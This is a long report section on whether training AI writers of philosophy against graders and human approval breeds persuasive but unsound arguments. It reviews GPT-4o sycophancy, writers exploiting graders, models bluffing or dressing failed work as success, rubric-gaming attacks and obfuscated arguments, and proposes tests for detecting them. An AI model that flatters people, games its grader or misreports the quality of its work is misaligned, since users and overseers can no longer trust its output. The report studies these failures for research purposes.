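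An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed more of the problem to feedback. OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". Neither account includes measurements, and OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

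How the update passed its checks is better documented. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one, based on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have settled the matter. It followed the users' reactions and launched the update.

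OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. The numbers could not have revealed the problem, because users' approval was both part of the training reward and the basis of the launch test. If training teaches a model to win approval by agreeing with people, a test of approval will record that as an improvement. Liu's team had the same problem when its reference scores rose because the reference model was open to the same persuasion as the grader. OpenAI's independent check was the testers' opinion, which was not expressed as a number.

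### What a philosophy grader measures

A grader that reads an essay against a rubric judges how good the argument is. Its score doesn't record whether it now accepts the conclusion, and a compliment gives it no reason to score the essay higher. An essay might persuade thousands of people and still deserve a low mark. The goal that bears directly on philosophy graders is therefore getting a reader to judge the argument good, and the figures on persuasion and approval don't carry over to them without further evidence.

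However, people's judgments of arguments are not independent of the other two. After their conversations in the 2026 study, people rated how strong their partner's arguments had been, how much they had learned and how much they had enjoyed the conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the models down and shortened their messages, the ratings for argument strength and learning each fell by about 11.8 points, and enjoyment fell by 6.4. Some of that drop may be justified, since a case with 37 claims can be stronger than one with 12. But inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with feeling that one had learned a lot as accurate claims were, so people weren't simply recognising better evidence.

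The charity experiment in the same study suggests that the ratings may also mislead because some people judge a persuader's methods by the result. People talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the model raised donations by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised them by 6.6. Afterwards, people rated the model higher on all fourteen questions about their partner's methods of persuasion, although the researchers had told it to use only one of the seven methods those questions covered. Hackenburg and colleagues note that such uniform ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

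Developers who train a grader on human ratings could pass these habits on to it. A grader trained on thumbs-up ratings of philosophical conversations would mostly learn what people enjoy reading, and one trained on changes of opinion would probably learn to reward writing that makes many claims. Cooper's raters are a better source because they rated how much a critique should weaken a position. Gretz's crowd workers judged whether an argument would be suitable for a speech, which depends partly on its effect on an audience.

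The instructions to a model grader can also mix up the questions. The DeepMind team's grader had to consider emotional appeal and the author's apparent credibility, and a moral essay can do well on both even if its argument fails.

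## Whether philosophy is more exposed than other subjects

None of the training runs so far needed philosophy to go wrong. Writers learned to exploit their graders on school mathematics and on questions about toddlers' elbows, and ChatGPT flattered people whatever they asked about. Philosophy might still be worse off than other subjects, and the argument that it is has five steps:

1. Philosophy has no answer key, and philosophers have no agreed method for producing one.
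2. Experts find incompatible positions plausible, so training a writer to be plausible need not lead it to the truth.
3. Later events rarely expose a philosophical mistake.
4. Hiring philosophers as graders doesn't solve the problem, because a writer can learn to persuade philosophers too.
5. Some bad arguments are so tangled that an expert who suspects a mistake can't find it.

Each step has to be truer of philosophy than of medicine or economics. Otherwise it shows only that philosophy shares a general problem.

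### Questions without an answer key

Cooper and colleagues call a question conceptual if nobody can look up the answer or find it by a method everyone accepts, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. Whether humans have free will is a conceptual question, unlike whether a chemical causes cancer. Many subjects contain both kinds of question. In voting theory, a logician can prove that a list of requirements for a fair voting rule is inconsistent, but cannot prove which requirements a fair rule ought to meet.

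Philosophy, too, has some claims that can be checked and others that can't. In the comments on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, a July 2026 post on a news site for philosophers, Patrick Lin wrote that, outside logic, philosophical questions usually have no clear answer that anyone can verify. Matthew Braham replied that philosophers can check some of their claims, such as Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is", and Kant's claim that the different versions of his basic moral principle are equivalent (which Braham thinks is false). The two are mostly talking about different things. Braham's examples concern whether one claim follows from another, and a grader can get that right or wrong, as Opus 4 did with Aunt Dahlia's beliefs. Lin's point covers the questions that most people associate with philosophy, such as which moral theory is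 correct.

Philosophy isn't the only subject with questions that have no answer key. Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues say in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that it involves many "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They expect models that automate this research to make errors nobody detects, even if the models aren't trying to deceive anyone. The problem depends more on the kind of question than on the subject, but philosophy has an unusually large share of questions without an answer key.

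### No story to show the grader

The dispute over the 2024 study of misled readers suggests a further difficulty, though neither side drew this inference. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repaired the experiment partly by showing the writer and the grader the whole story, and training then made the writer more accurate. This repair was possible because the story settled the questions. No text settles whether people have free will, so a developer can't make the equivalent repair for an essay on that subject.

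A developer can have part of a philosophy essay checked against sources. If the essay claims that Hume thought freedom and determinism were compatible, a grader with Hume's book can check. That would catch invented quotations and misreported views, but the grader still wouldn't know whether Hume was right.

But the grader in the 2024 study was missing evidence that existed, which is usually not true of a philosophy grader. The premises and steps of an argument are on the page, and judging them seldom takes an experiment. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog notes that philosophy is mostly a priori, meaning that people do it by thinking rather than observing. The blogger uses this to argue that AI could make philosophical progress quickly, but it also means that a philosophy grader has most of the evidence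 a human expert would have.

In that respect philosophy is closer to the DeepMind mathematics experiment than to the reading task. The mathematics grader had everything it needed on the page and still rewarded bad solutions because it wasn't good enough at mathematics, so a better grader would have helped. The lack of a source text is therefore less of a problem for the grader than it first seems. It is a bigger problem for the developer, who has nothing to compare the grader's verdicts with.

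### Plausible to whom?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known, according to Forethought, for his work on cryptography and metaphilosophy (the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress), has raised this worry for years in online discussions. He observes that people who begin confused about philosophy can come to find several incompatible philosophies highly plausible, depending on where they started and what they read. His examples are analytic, continental and non-Western philosophy. He sees little assurance that an AI system that learns to produce whatever people find plausible will arrive at the truth.

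Suppose experts divide evenly among three positions, no two of which can both be true. At least two thirds of the experts then favour a false position. If a grader has learned one camp's judgments, and there is no reason to think that camp is the right one, it would reward the true position at most a third of the time.

The other participant in one of these discussions answered that Dai had no real alternative. A developer could have a model imitate human philosophers, train it on questions where people are confident and hope that the skill carries over, or reward it for consistency. On this view, each option either relies on what people find plausible or is unlikely to work. The same participant pointed out that people thinking through ideas on their own also keep the ones that seem good.

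In response, Dai proposed training the system in some way that doesn't directly reward plausibility, finding an independent reason to think it competent at philosophy, and using people's sense of what is plausible only to catch errors. In this report's terms, human judgment would supply the reference score and never the training score. The advice is sound as far as it goes, and it fits the medical studies, where the physicians' criteria were informative because the writer hadn't trained on them. But it leaves open what the training reward should be. Dai says that ideally people would first solve metaphilosophy, which nobody is close to doing.

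Cooper and colleagues offer a more practical answer. They accept that experts can't agree on conclusions, but think arguments are easier and less contentious to judge, especially if the judge knows what has already been said. In their example, Alice proposes utilitarianism. Bob could object that our moral reactions to the trolley problem, where a person can save several lives by sacrificing one, seem to depend on more than the consequences. Or he could object that utilitarianism has problems if the amount of good in the universe is infinite.

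Someone with no opinion about utilitarianism can still say a lot about these objections. The trolley objection attacks something more central to the theory than the infinity objection does, but it always relies on an appeal to intuition. Bob can make the infinity objection very hard to dispute, but it becomes nearly irrelevant if Alice has said that she is only concerned with finite cases. A simple version of the trolley objection is weak if she has already discussed the theory's counterintuitive verdicts.

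Cooper and colleagues admit that their thesis is hard to justify theoretically. Their evidence is that philosophers have settled few large debates, yet people on both sides often agree on which arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. Their own raters also agreed closely after discussion, which supports the thesis.

This greatly weakens Dai's step, at least for training a writer. A developer who wants better arguments doesn't need the grader to be right about whether utilitarianism is true, because the grader could reward good arguments for and against it.

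It is easier to agree that an objection is important than that it succeeds. Most philosophers regard the trolley cases as important but disagree about whether they refute anything. A sound argument also needs true premises, and in philosophy people often disagree about the premises. If an essay argues flawlessly from the premise that only consequences matter, a grader who doubts that premise has to decide how much to deduct. Graders who judge arguments instead of conclusions can assess validity, relevance and fair treatment of opponents without settling such disagreements, but they can't avoid them when an argument depends on a contested intuition.

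### Mistakes that nothing exposes

In most subjects, a developer who has trained a model to write misleadingly may eventually find out, because someone acts on its advice and the advice fails. A bridge designed on a false assumption may fall down, and a forecast turns out right or wrong when the date arrives. Nothing comparable happens to a bad theory of personal identity, so a model that writes philosophy could be wrong indefinitely without anyone running into the consequences.

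Philosophers do discard mistakes, though. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of logical positivism, the view that a statement is meaningless unless observation or logic can verify it. Serious philosophers once held this view, and Bentham's Bulldog plausibly claims that philosophers now know it is false, though they didn't learn this from an experiment. The post also lists things everyone knows but can't verify, such as that the universe wasn't created five minutes ago with the appearance of great age.

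So argument can expose a philosophical error, but it is slow and depends on people being free to keep objecting. Dai accepts that this works to some extent. He thinks people are prone to accept bad philosophical ideas but have some "mysterious" way of making progress together over the long run. He fears that AI systems will make people more prone to accept bad ideas and disrupt their progress. An AI writer that produces persuasive defences of a mistaken view faster than people can answer them would do both.

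The difference between philosophy and other subjects is one of degree. An economist may wait years to see whether a policy worked, only for colleagues to attribute the result to something else. In any subject, real-world results also come too late to help during training, because the grader scores each draft immediately. But in medicine a developer can test the grader on cases where the outcome is known. Philosophy has very few such cases, so the difficulty of testing graders is a better reason than most to think philosophy is especially exposed.

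### Persuading the philosophers

People who worry about highly persuasive AI object that having professional philosophers judge the essays, the obvious remedy, trains a model to produce arguments that sound good to philosophers, which may not be the correct ones. One proposal is to use questions with provable right answers and penalise the model whenever a judge approves of a provably wrong answer. Its author admits it has major problems and probably wouldn't work. It also can't help with the philosophical questions that most need it, because nobody can prove the judge wrong on those.

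The objection applies to every expert. The programmers in Wen's study could run the code, but they still accepted the model's wrong programs as correct more often after it was trained. Philosophers may be better than most people at spotting a bad inference, because much of their training is in doing this, but they can't test an essay by running it.

Human philosophers also learn from approval. Students write for markers, and academics write for referees and hiring committees. If training on approval reliably produced sophistry, we would expect philosophy to be full of sophists, but only its harsher critics say that it is.

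A philosopher, however, might receive a hundred referees' reports in a career, while the moral essays in the DeepMind study went through about 87,000 comparisons in a single small run (780 prompts, 28 pairs of essays each, judged in both orders, in two passes). In Gao's experiments the damage appeared only after the model had moved some distance from where it started, and a hundred reports may not move a philosopher that far.

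Human referees are also roughly as able as the authors they judge, and other philosophers can build a reputation by exposing a published mistake. Equal ability isn't enough, since in the DeepMind study the same model wrote and graded the essays, and they still drifted towards whatever it scored highly. Rivals with a reason to object may be the more important safeguard. The critic in the mathematics experiment is an attempt to provide such a rival.

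A human author also judges the argument before anyone else does. In the Daily Nous post, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that journals should reject papers written by AI. Readers have limited time and often lack the expertise to assess every detail, so they rely on what he calls evidence about evidence. If an expert wrote a paper and chose each word, that is some reason to think its argument deserves attention, and publication in a journal is another. Schwitzgebel says readers have less reason to take a paper seriously if a language model wrote it and the human author merely agreed with it afterwards, even if the words are exactly the same.

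His argument is about authorship and doesn't mention training, so extending it to training is an inference from the earlier cases. Good prose used to be modest evidence of careful thought, because the two usually came from the same effort. Training on a grader's approval can improve the prose without improving the thought, so polish in the resulting essay is weaker evidence of careful thought than it would be in a human's essay.

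One commenter on Daily Nous, who had experimented with giving Claude half-written papers, said that some of the reasoning it generated was hard to follow and that they had no confidence it made sense. When reading human authors, the commenter had always assumed that a difficult passage would be worth working through.

There are good objections to Schwitzgebel. The philosopher Dale Miller replied that publication in a leading journal is such strong evidence of quality that it hardly matters who wrote the paper. Another commenter answered that papers in top journals vary dramatically in quality, and that the author has usually thought about the topic far more than the referees have. Newer models may also overturn Schwitzgebel's claim that human experts think better than language models. But even if these objections are right, the connection between polish and thought is still lost, because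 it depends on how the model learned to write.

Mathematics has this problem too. The Leiden Declaration on AI and Mathematics, which Lin quoted, warns that automated techniques produce plausible arguments that are hard to distinguish from correct proofs. Mathematicians can translate a proof into a formal language and have a computer check it, though the declaration says the translation has its own difficulties. Philosophers can do this only for the rare argument whose terms are precise enough.

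### Arguments too tangled to refute

In 2020 Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, which came out of research on debate. A dishonest debater presents a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it, and the honest debater can tell that the conclusion is wrong but can't find the mistake. Saying that there must be one doesn't help, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a long argument that was sound, and the judge can't tell the two situations apart.

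Suppose an argument has 50 steps, and each looks 98% likely to be right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. A judge who examines any single step will find it convincing, although the argument probably contains an error. A critic with 150 words, like the ones in the mathematics experiment, has little chance of explaining what is wrong.

Cooper and colleagues consider the problem at least as relevant to philosophy as to other areas, and added the clarity score to their rubric partly because of it. They don't argue for the comparison in detail, and there are reasons to doubt it. A philosophy paper rarely has 50 steps. Its central argument may have four or five, which an expert can hold in mind at once. Long chains of reasoning are more typical of mathematics, engineering and law.

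A philosophical argument can be hard to check even when it is short. The Aunt Dahlia argument has only three lines, and a good model misjudged where it went wrong. A word such as "free" or "reason" can change its meaning slightly between lines, and the author can deny that it did. Definitions normally prevent this in mathematics, but philosophers often dispute the definition itself, so the critic and the author can go on disagreeing about whether there is a mistake at all.

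Cooper's rubric marks down anything unclear, which reduces the reward for tangled writing. It could also teach a model to avoid difficult ideas, since some good philosophy is hard to follow on a first reading. Nobody seems to have measured whether obfuscation is more common or more effective in philosophy than in other subjects, so the claim that it makes philosophy more exposed is mostly a guess.

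### Is judging philosophy easier than writing it?

The most general reply to all five steps is that a grader doesn't have to be as good as the writer. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike (2022) called it a very general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. Leike, who was leading alignment research at OpenAI, later told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the principle holds for many tasks people care about, including alignment research. Checking a completed sudoku, for example, is much easier than solving one. If philosophy is similar, a weaker grader could train a much better writer.

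In the discussion that followed the 2022 post, Dai said that alignment research depends partly on philosophy and asked whether Leike expected to automate philosophy as well. Dai saw two ways this could fail. The models might never get good enough, or they might change the course of philosophical progress so that people accepted conclusions they wouldn't have reached on their own.

Leike was less optimistic about philosophy than about technical research, because philosophy is often much harder to evaluate. He wasn't sure that his general principle, that evaluating work is easier than producing it, always held for philosophy. He could easily imagine an AI writing a charismatic manifesto that was very persuasive and very difficult to refute, but he found it harder to imagine the same for claims about mathematics, algorithms or data.

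Leike remained optimistic because he thought alignment didn't need much new philosophy. He counted much of decision theory and game theory as ordinary model capabilities, and he thought people could postpone the question of which beings deserve moral consideration. Dai replied that even a short list of unsolved problems is a problem. He also asked Leike how likely it was that automated philosophy would seem to work while everyone was being fooled by persuasive but wrong arguments. Leike gave no estimate in the published exchange.

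Leike largely agreed with Dai on the narrow question of whether philosophical arguments are easier to judge than to write, so it would be a mistake to cite him against the view that philosophy is specially exposed. He has also said it is an open question how much easier evaluation is without feedback from the real world, which philosophers nearly always lack. His example is reviewers judging code they aren't allowed to run.

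Bentham's Bulldog argues that the principle holds for philosophy, since it is easier to see that Derek Parfit, one of the most admired moral philosophers of the last century, was doing very good philosophy than to do philosophy at his level. The post bases a plan called the escalating ladder on this. Human philosophers grade AI systems until the systems are somewhat better at philosophy than they are. Those systems then grade the next generation, and so on, with each grader judging writers a little better than itself. Graders are meant to assess competence, not whether they agree with the conclusions.

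Parfit's example is convincing for his own work, but he wrote to satisfy himself and his colleagues, and nobody selected his books from thousands of drafts because a particular reader liked them. The ladder needs graders that can still recognise good philosophy when the writer has been learning what they reward. The mathematics experiment tested something close to one rung, with a grader slightly weaker than the writer, and the writer's accuracy rose for a while and then fell. Each later rung would start with the previous graders' mistakes.

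Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several different systems and trusting them where they agree. That would help if their errors were independent, but systems that learned from similar text and similar graders could converge on the same attractive mistake. Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions, and allows that the ideal Kantian might be no better or worse at philosophy than the ideal utilitarian, in which case the ladder would never converge.

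The post's other proposal, from Carl Shulman, avoids training on approval. Developers would build several very capable systems that reason in different ways, with some perhaps relying more on intuition and others more on simplicity. They would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts and mathematics, and then ask the best performers about philosophy. No grader would reward a philosophical essay, so the systems couldn't learn to please one. This proposal comes closest of any in the debate to meeting Dai's condition that plausibility shouldn't be the training target.

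It depends on good reasoning in physics carrying over to philosophy. The post concedes that it might not, because philosophy may depend on starting from the right intuitions, and success in physics might not select for those.

### Could training on mathematics and code make it worse?

Some people suspect that models are getting better at checkable questions at the expense of philosophy. The post *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* asks whether the heavy reinforcement learning behind recent progress in mathematics and code is weakening models' ability to think about open questions. If so, a copy of a model saved before that training might be better at philosophy than the final version.

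The post describes several ways this could happen. Training concentrates a model's answers on the kinds of solution that earned rewards, so the model may have fewer distinct ideas. Training also usually gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance. A model with that habit might treat a contested question as settled, or accept a confused question that a philosopher would refuse to answer as asked. Training may also make the model's writing worse.

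The evidence is thin. On some mathematics and code tests, models with this training did better than versions without it when given one attempt, but solved fewer problems when given many. Other researchers report that longer and more careful training widens the range of problems a model can solve. OpenAI's o3 invented answers to factual questions about people 33% of the time, compared with 16% for its predecessor o1, which fits the worry about guessing. But those questions had answers, and according to the post, nobody seems to have measured whether models increasingly treat open questions as settled. Much of the narrowing also began before this kind of training, and some of the ideas that seem lost may return with a different prompt.

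Cooper's results count against the strongest version of the claim. Within each company, newer models were generally better at judging philosophical critiques, although they had presumably had more training on mathematics and code. Longer reasoning barely helped those models, perhaps because practice on mathematics and code doesn't carry over to philosophy, but that doesn't show that such practice does harm. Both results concern judging other people's arguments, whereas the post is mainly about coming up with ideas, so the most important part of the claim remains untested.

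A related complaint rests on more direct observation, though from only one organisation. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* says that current models seem to barely try on conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check, and often seem to be bluffing. The post attributes a related fault, the tendency to make unsuccessful work look successful, mainly to how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during training.

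If either complaint is right, philosophy starts from a worse position than other subjects, because even a fairly good grader has little to reward when the writer rarely produces a sound draft. The post on checkpoints warns that the obvious shortcut, training against a model that judges philosophical quality, would pull the writer towards whatever the judge already believes, and so cause the same narrowing in a different way.

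In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Dai noted that image generators were much worse at hands than at everything else they drew, and warned that AI philosophy could similarly lag behind science and technology. The comparison may be too optimistic, because flawed philosophy is harder to spot than a badly drawn hand.

### Which steps survive

Some philosophical questions have no answer key, but such questions are also common in alignment research and strategy. Experts find incompatible philosophical conclusions plausible, though this is much less true of arguments unless a premise is itself in dispute. Later events also rarely show whether a philosophical answer was right, and this separates philosophy from medicine and engineering more clearly than any other difference considered here.

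The other two steps don't distinguish philosophy very well from other subjects. Philosophers are open to persuasion, but so were the programmers, who had better ways to check. Tangled arguments are a danger in any subject, and arguments in philosophy are usually shorter.

The case that sophistry would go unnoticed in philosophy is stronger than the case that training would produce more of it there. Mathematics has an answer key, and the DeepMind writer still learned to exploit its grader, though the key let the researchers see it happening. The one study described earlier that trained writers in several subjects also doesn't support the idea that less checkable subjects suffer more, since only general writing improved, at least according to model judges. Nobody has run the same experiment on philosophy, and anyone who did would first have to decide what to measure the results against.

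## Telling better philosophy from more convincing philosophy

A lab that trains a model to write philosophy can't mark the model's conclusions right or wrong, but it can compare the model before and after training on measures other than the grader's score. If the model's reasoning has improved, it should do better on the few philosophical tasks that have checkable answers, and careful readers should find fewer mistakes in its essays. If only its prose has improved, its results on these measures will stay the same or get worse. Several experiments have tested parts of this comparison, mostly on models that weren't in training at the time.

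### Definitions and counterexamples

Philosophers often propose a definition and then look for counterexamples. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice is paying back what one owes, and Socrates asks whether a person should return a weapon to a friend who has since gone mad. A counterexample like this is easier to judge than a theory of justice, because the reader only has to decide whether the definition implies that returning the weapon is just, and whether that implication is wrong.

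In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) tested whether language models can do this repeatedly. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote simple definitions of twenty concepts, such as "a person you like who also likes you" for "friend". One copy of a model described a case that the definition would misclassify, another copy revised the definition, and the cycle repeated. In some runs, three models from different companies took turns for fifty rounds, and in others Claude Opus 4.5 played both parts for ten rounds.

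Five people, the two authors and three philosophy graduate students, judged sixty of Opus's counterexamples from the early rounds. They accepted 32% on average, while Opus accepted 60% of the same ones. Of the people's 300 verdicts, 204 were rejections, and in 96 of those cases (47%) Opus accepted the counterexample. If the people were right, that is a very high false acceptance rate for a strong model.

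Any two of the people gave the same verdict only 57% to 78% of the time, so they weren't always right. Opus agreed with their majority 68% of the time, and its ratings of each counterexample's importance roughly followed theirs. It seems to have recognised much the same differences in quality but accepted counterexamples more readily. It also argued differently. For example, one counterexample assumed that children's make-believe with no fixed rules is a game. Four of the five people said it isn't, but Opus accepted the counterexample and cited developmental psychologists and game theorists.

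Over fifty rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus's rating of the definitions' accuracy rose a little in the first two rounds and then stayed flat, while its rating of their conciseness fell from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5. The share of counterexamples that Opus considered valid fell from 48% to 9%. If this was because the definitions had become nearly impossible to refute, their accuracy rating should have kept rising.

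Drucker and Mahowald suggest instead that many repairs answered problems that didn't exist. A model given a bad counterexample still has to change something, so it adds a clause. The models were told not to merely list exceptions, but their later definitions increasingly looked like lists. About four times per Opus run, the definition of an expert gained and lost the requirement to understand principles. Showing the models all the earlier attempts didn't help. The repairing models may also favor longer definitions because they treat length as a sign of quality.

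No people played the game under the same conditions, so the study doesn't show that philosophers would have done better in fifty quick rounds. Some concepts may also have no exact definition, as Wittgenstein argued about games. Still, the game is a promising way to test the effects of training. A lab could give its writer the same definitions before and after training, and have both the model grader and philosophers judge the counterexamples and repairs. If the grader accepted more of them after training and the philosophers didn't, the writer would have become more convincing to the grader but no better at the task. The game wouldn't test whether an essay says something worth saying, since a definition of friendship can survive every counterexample without explaining why friendship matters.

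### Validity and proofs

Logic can settle whether a conclusion follows from its premises. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested fourteen models on syllogisms, short arguments such as "All A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". Six models judged validity correctly more than 95% of the time, and five scored below 70%. Across all the models, the verdicts matched logical validity 81.7% of the time but the believability of the conclusion only 56.2%. So the models mostly judged the form of the argument, not whether its conclusion sounded true.

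A proof checker is stricter still, because it is an ordinary program and writing style doesn't affect its result. In *Case study* (2026), Claude wrote a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational for a checker called LPTP. The checker either accepted each part or reported the first incorrect step, and Claude tried again after each error. A philosophy lab could have its writer restate each essay's main argument as numbered premises, translate them into logic and count how many arguments are valid before and after training.

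Checking a formal translation of an argument wouldn't show whether the premises are true, and the translation can hide a mistake. For example, someone might argue that everyone always does what they want, that anyone who always does what they want is selfish, and that everyone is therefore selfish. The first premise is true only if "what they want" can include helping other people, and the second only if it can't. If the translator uses one symbol for both meanings, the checker will accept the argument.

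Philosophers call this shift in meaning equivocation, and some models are bad at resisting it. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) first checked that a model knew the answer to a factual question and kept that answer when told a falsehood without any argument. They then showed it up to three arguments for the falsehood, all built on one of ten fallacies. The largest Llama 3.1 model avoided the wrong answer 77.2% of the time across all ten fallacies, but only 57.0% of the time against straw men, which attack a distorted version of a view, and 29.4% against equivocation. Newer models may do better. DeepSeek-V3 averaged about 90% on one set of questions and also did well against equivocation.

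The team used only questions with verifiable answers because, in a debate with no right answer, a model that changes its position may have fallen for a fallacy or just changed its opinion.

### Arguing both sides

Two essays with contradictory conclusions can't both be sound, even if both are thoughtful. Suppose a writer argues for and against each of 100 claims in separate essays, and a grader judges whether each essay is sound. If the grader accepts both essays on 40 of the claims, it has accepted at least 40 unsound essays, and we know this without working out which ones they are. If the number of such claims rises to 60 during training, so does the minimum number of unsound essays accepted, which is a good reason to suspect that the writer has become better at making unsound arguments convincing.

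This test works only if the grader is asked to judge soundness. A grader that scores how far an argument should move an undecided reader could reasonably give both essays high marks. The test would also fail to detect a grader that strongly favors one position, since it could accept every essay for that position and reject every essay against it, regardless of quality.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), all four models tested won debates more often when they argued for what they believed. The experiment started with 300 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 on which each model gave a consistent answer when the wording changed. It treated that answer as the model's belief. The models then debated in pairs, arguing both for and against their beliefs, and Claude 3.5 Haiku picked the winning side.

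The team then had a version of GPT-5 compare pairs of arguments, one for and one against a model's own belief, both written by that model. GPT-5 rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence, even though the models were more persuasive when arguing for their beliefs. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and produces more elaborate stories, which may look like quality, but they doubt that findings about human liars apply to AI.

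A simpler explanation is that Haiku already favored certain positions. In the debates where both sides wrote at once, it picked the same side of a question 84.5% of the time, whichever models were arguing. Some questions were lopsided, such as whether a judge should take a bribe. If Haiku and the debaters favored the same answers to these questions, the debaters would win by defending those answers even with ordinary arguments. A model on the unpopular side might then cite more evidence because its position is harder to defend. No people judged the debates or the arguments, so neither result shows which arguments were better.

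The experiment also suggests another check. When a prompt described the judge as someone who would oppose a model's view, the model switched to the judge's side much more often than when the prompt gave no description. A philosophy lab could let its writer choose its own thesis and tell it that the reader is a utilitarian in one run and a Kantian in another. An untrained model may already choose theses to suit the reader, so the lab would need to run this test before and after training. If the writer does this more often after training, it has learned to please the reader.

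### Questions with no good answer

Sometimes the evidence doesn't settle a question, and an honest writer says so. A writer that has learned to please a grader may give a confident answer anyway, and the grader's rubric may encourage it. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 169 such tasks, each with a closed set of documents and a question that can't be answered from them. A separate record, called a certificate, lists what an honest answer may and may not claim.

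For each task, one model wrote a rubric without seeing the certificate. Claude Opus 5 then wrote the answer most likely to score well on that rubric, and a smaller Claude model scored it alongside an honest answer. The attack succeeded if the dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one and another copy of Opus 5 found that it violated the certificate.

In one task, the documents reported no trials of the drug ivermectin for preventing COVID-19, but the question required a single percentage, without hedging, for the probability that it works. Claude Sonnet's rubric gave full credit for "0.0%" on the reasoning that no trials meant zero probability. The attacker gave that answer and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, which explained that the documents give no probability, scored 36.

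On the 150 tasks used to compare all eleven rubric-writing models, attacks succeeded against between 8% (Claude Opus 5) and 26% (GPT-5.4-mini) of rubrics. On 45 harder tasks, they succeeded against 36% to 98%. Rubrics based directly on the certificates resisted all 45 attacks, but that result is partly circular because the same certificates were used to determine what counted as dishonest. A crude rubric that rewarded decisive, well-cited answers and penalised hedging failed on 64% of the hard tasks, and seven of the eleven models did no better. The team thinks specific criteria can show attackers what to write. For example, if a rubric requires a threshold, the attacker knows to state one. Adding a sentence to the prompt about rewarding faithful use of the evidence lowered the failure rate for all three models tested, but 22% to 49% of their rubrics still failed.

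These are worst-case figures, because the attacker was told to score well regardless of honesty. In a smaller test, a model that never saw the rubric wrote five ordinary answers to each of 18 questions. On five questions, none of the answers was honest, so no rubric could have led to an honest choice. On the other thirteen, the answer that scored highest on the rubric was always honest. Training probably falls between these two tests, because nobody tells the writer to cheat, but the process searches through far more than five answers.

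A philosophical version could ask the writer to prove that the soul is immortal using only Descartes' argument that he can't doubt his own existence. The premise doesn't support that conclusion, and a good writer would say so. If training makes the writer more likely to produce the "proof", the writer has become less honest, even if the grader gives the result a high score. A lab would also need answerable questions, so that a writer couldn't pass by refusing everything. Qin and colleagues included 48, but even their crude rubric passed the ones they tried it on, so those questions were too easy to distinguish good rubrics from bad ones.

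The test covers only questions that nearly everyone agrees are unanswerable from the material given. Philosophers disagree about which philosophical questions are unanswerable. Some think the problem of free will has been solved, and others think the question makes no sense. A writer could also learn to recognise trick questions and still argue badly on ordinary ones.

### Planting flaws

It is easier to agree that a step in an argument is broken if somebody broke it on purpose. Suppose a lab collects 100 short arguments in which philosophers have found no flaw, and plants one serious mistake in a copy of each. The writer turns all 200 into essays, once before training and once after, and a fixed grader accepts or rejects each essay. These results are invented:

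| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sound essays accepted, out of 100 | 80 | 85 |
| Flawed essays accepted, out of 100 | 30 | 55 |
| Total accepted | 110 | 140 |
| Gap between sound and flawed | 50 points | 30 points |
| Sound share of accepted essays | 73% | 61% |

Of the thirty extra acceptances, 25 are for flawed essays, and the grader has become worse at telling flawed essays from sound ones. A developer who saw only the total would mistake this for progress. The arguments haven't changed, so the extra acceptances must come from how the writer presents them. The five extra sound essays may have been accepted because the writing became clearer.

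The grader might simply have become easier to please across the board, which would be a smaller problem. Signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to study how people tell signals from noise, can separate the two possibilities:

*d′ = z(share of sound essays accepted) − z(share of flawed essays accepted)*

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes about 0.84 and 30% becomes about −0.52. A higher *d′* means the grader is better at telling sound essays from flawed ones. In the example, *d′* falls from about 1.37 to 0.91. If it had stayed at 1.37 and the grader had accepted 85 sound essays, it would have accepted about 37 flawed ones instead of 55. The grader accepted the other 18 because the flaws had become harder to see.

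*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang et al., 2026) found mostly the milder problem. In the study, 14 models judged answers to questions about images, sometimes with a plausible explanation attached. With a plain explanation, the judges rejected 29.7% of wrong answers, down from 42.4%, and 12.6% of right answers, down from 23.3%. On average, their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (*d′*) hardly changed. Their overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, because accepting more right answers almost made up for accepting more wrong ones. The writer of the explanations was not trained to please these judges, so one that was might do more damage.

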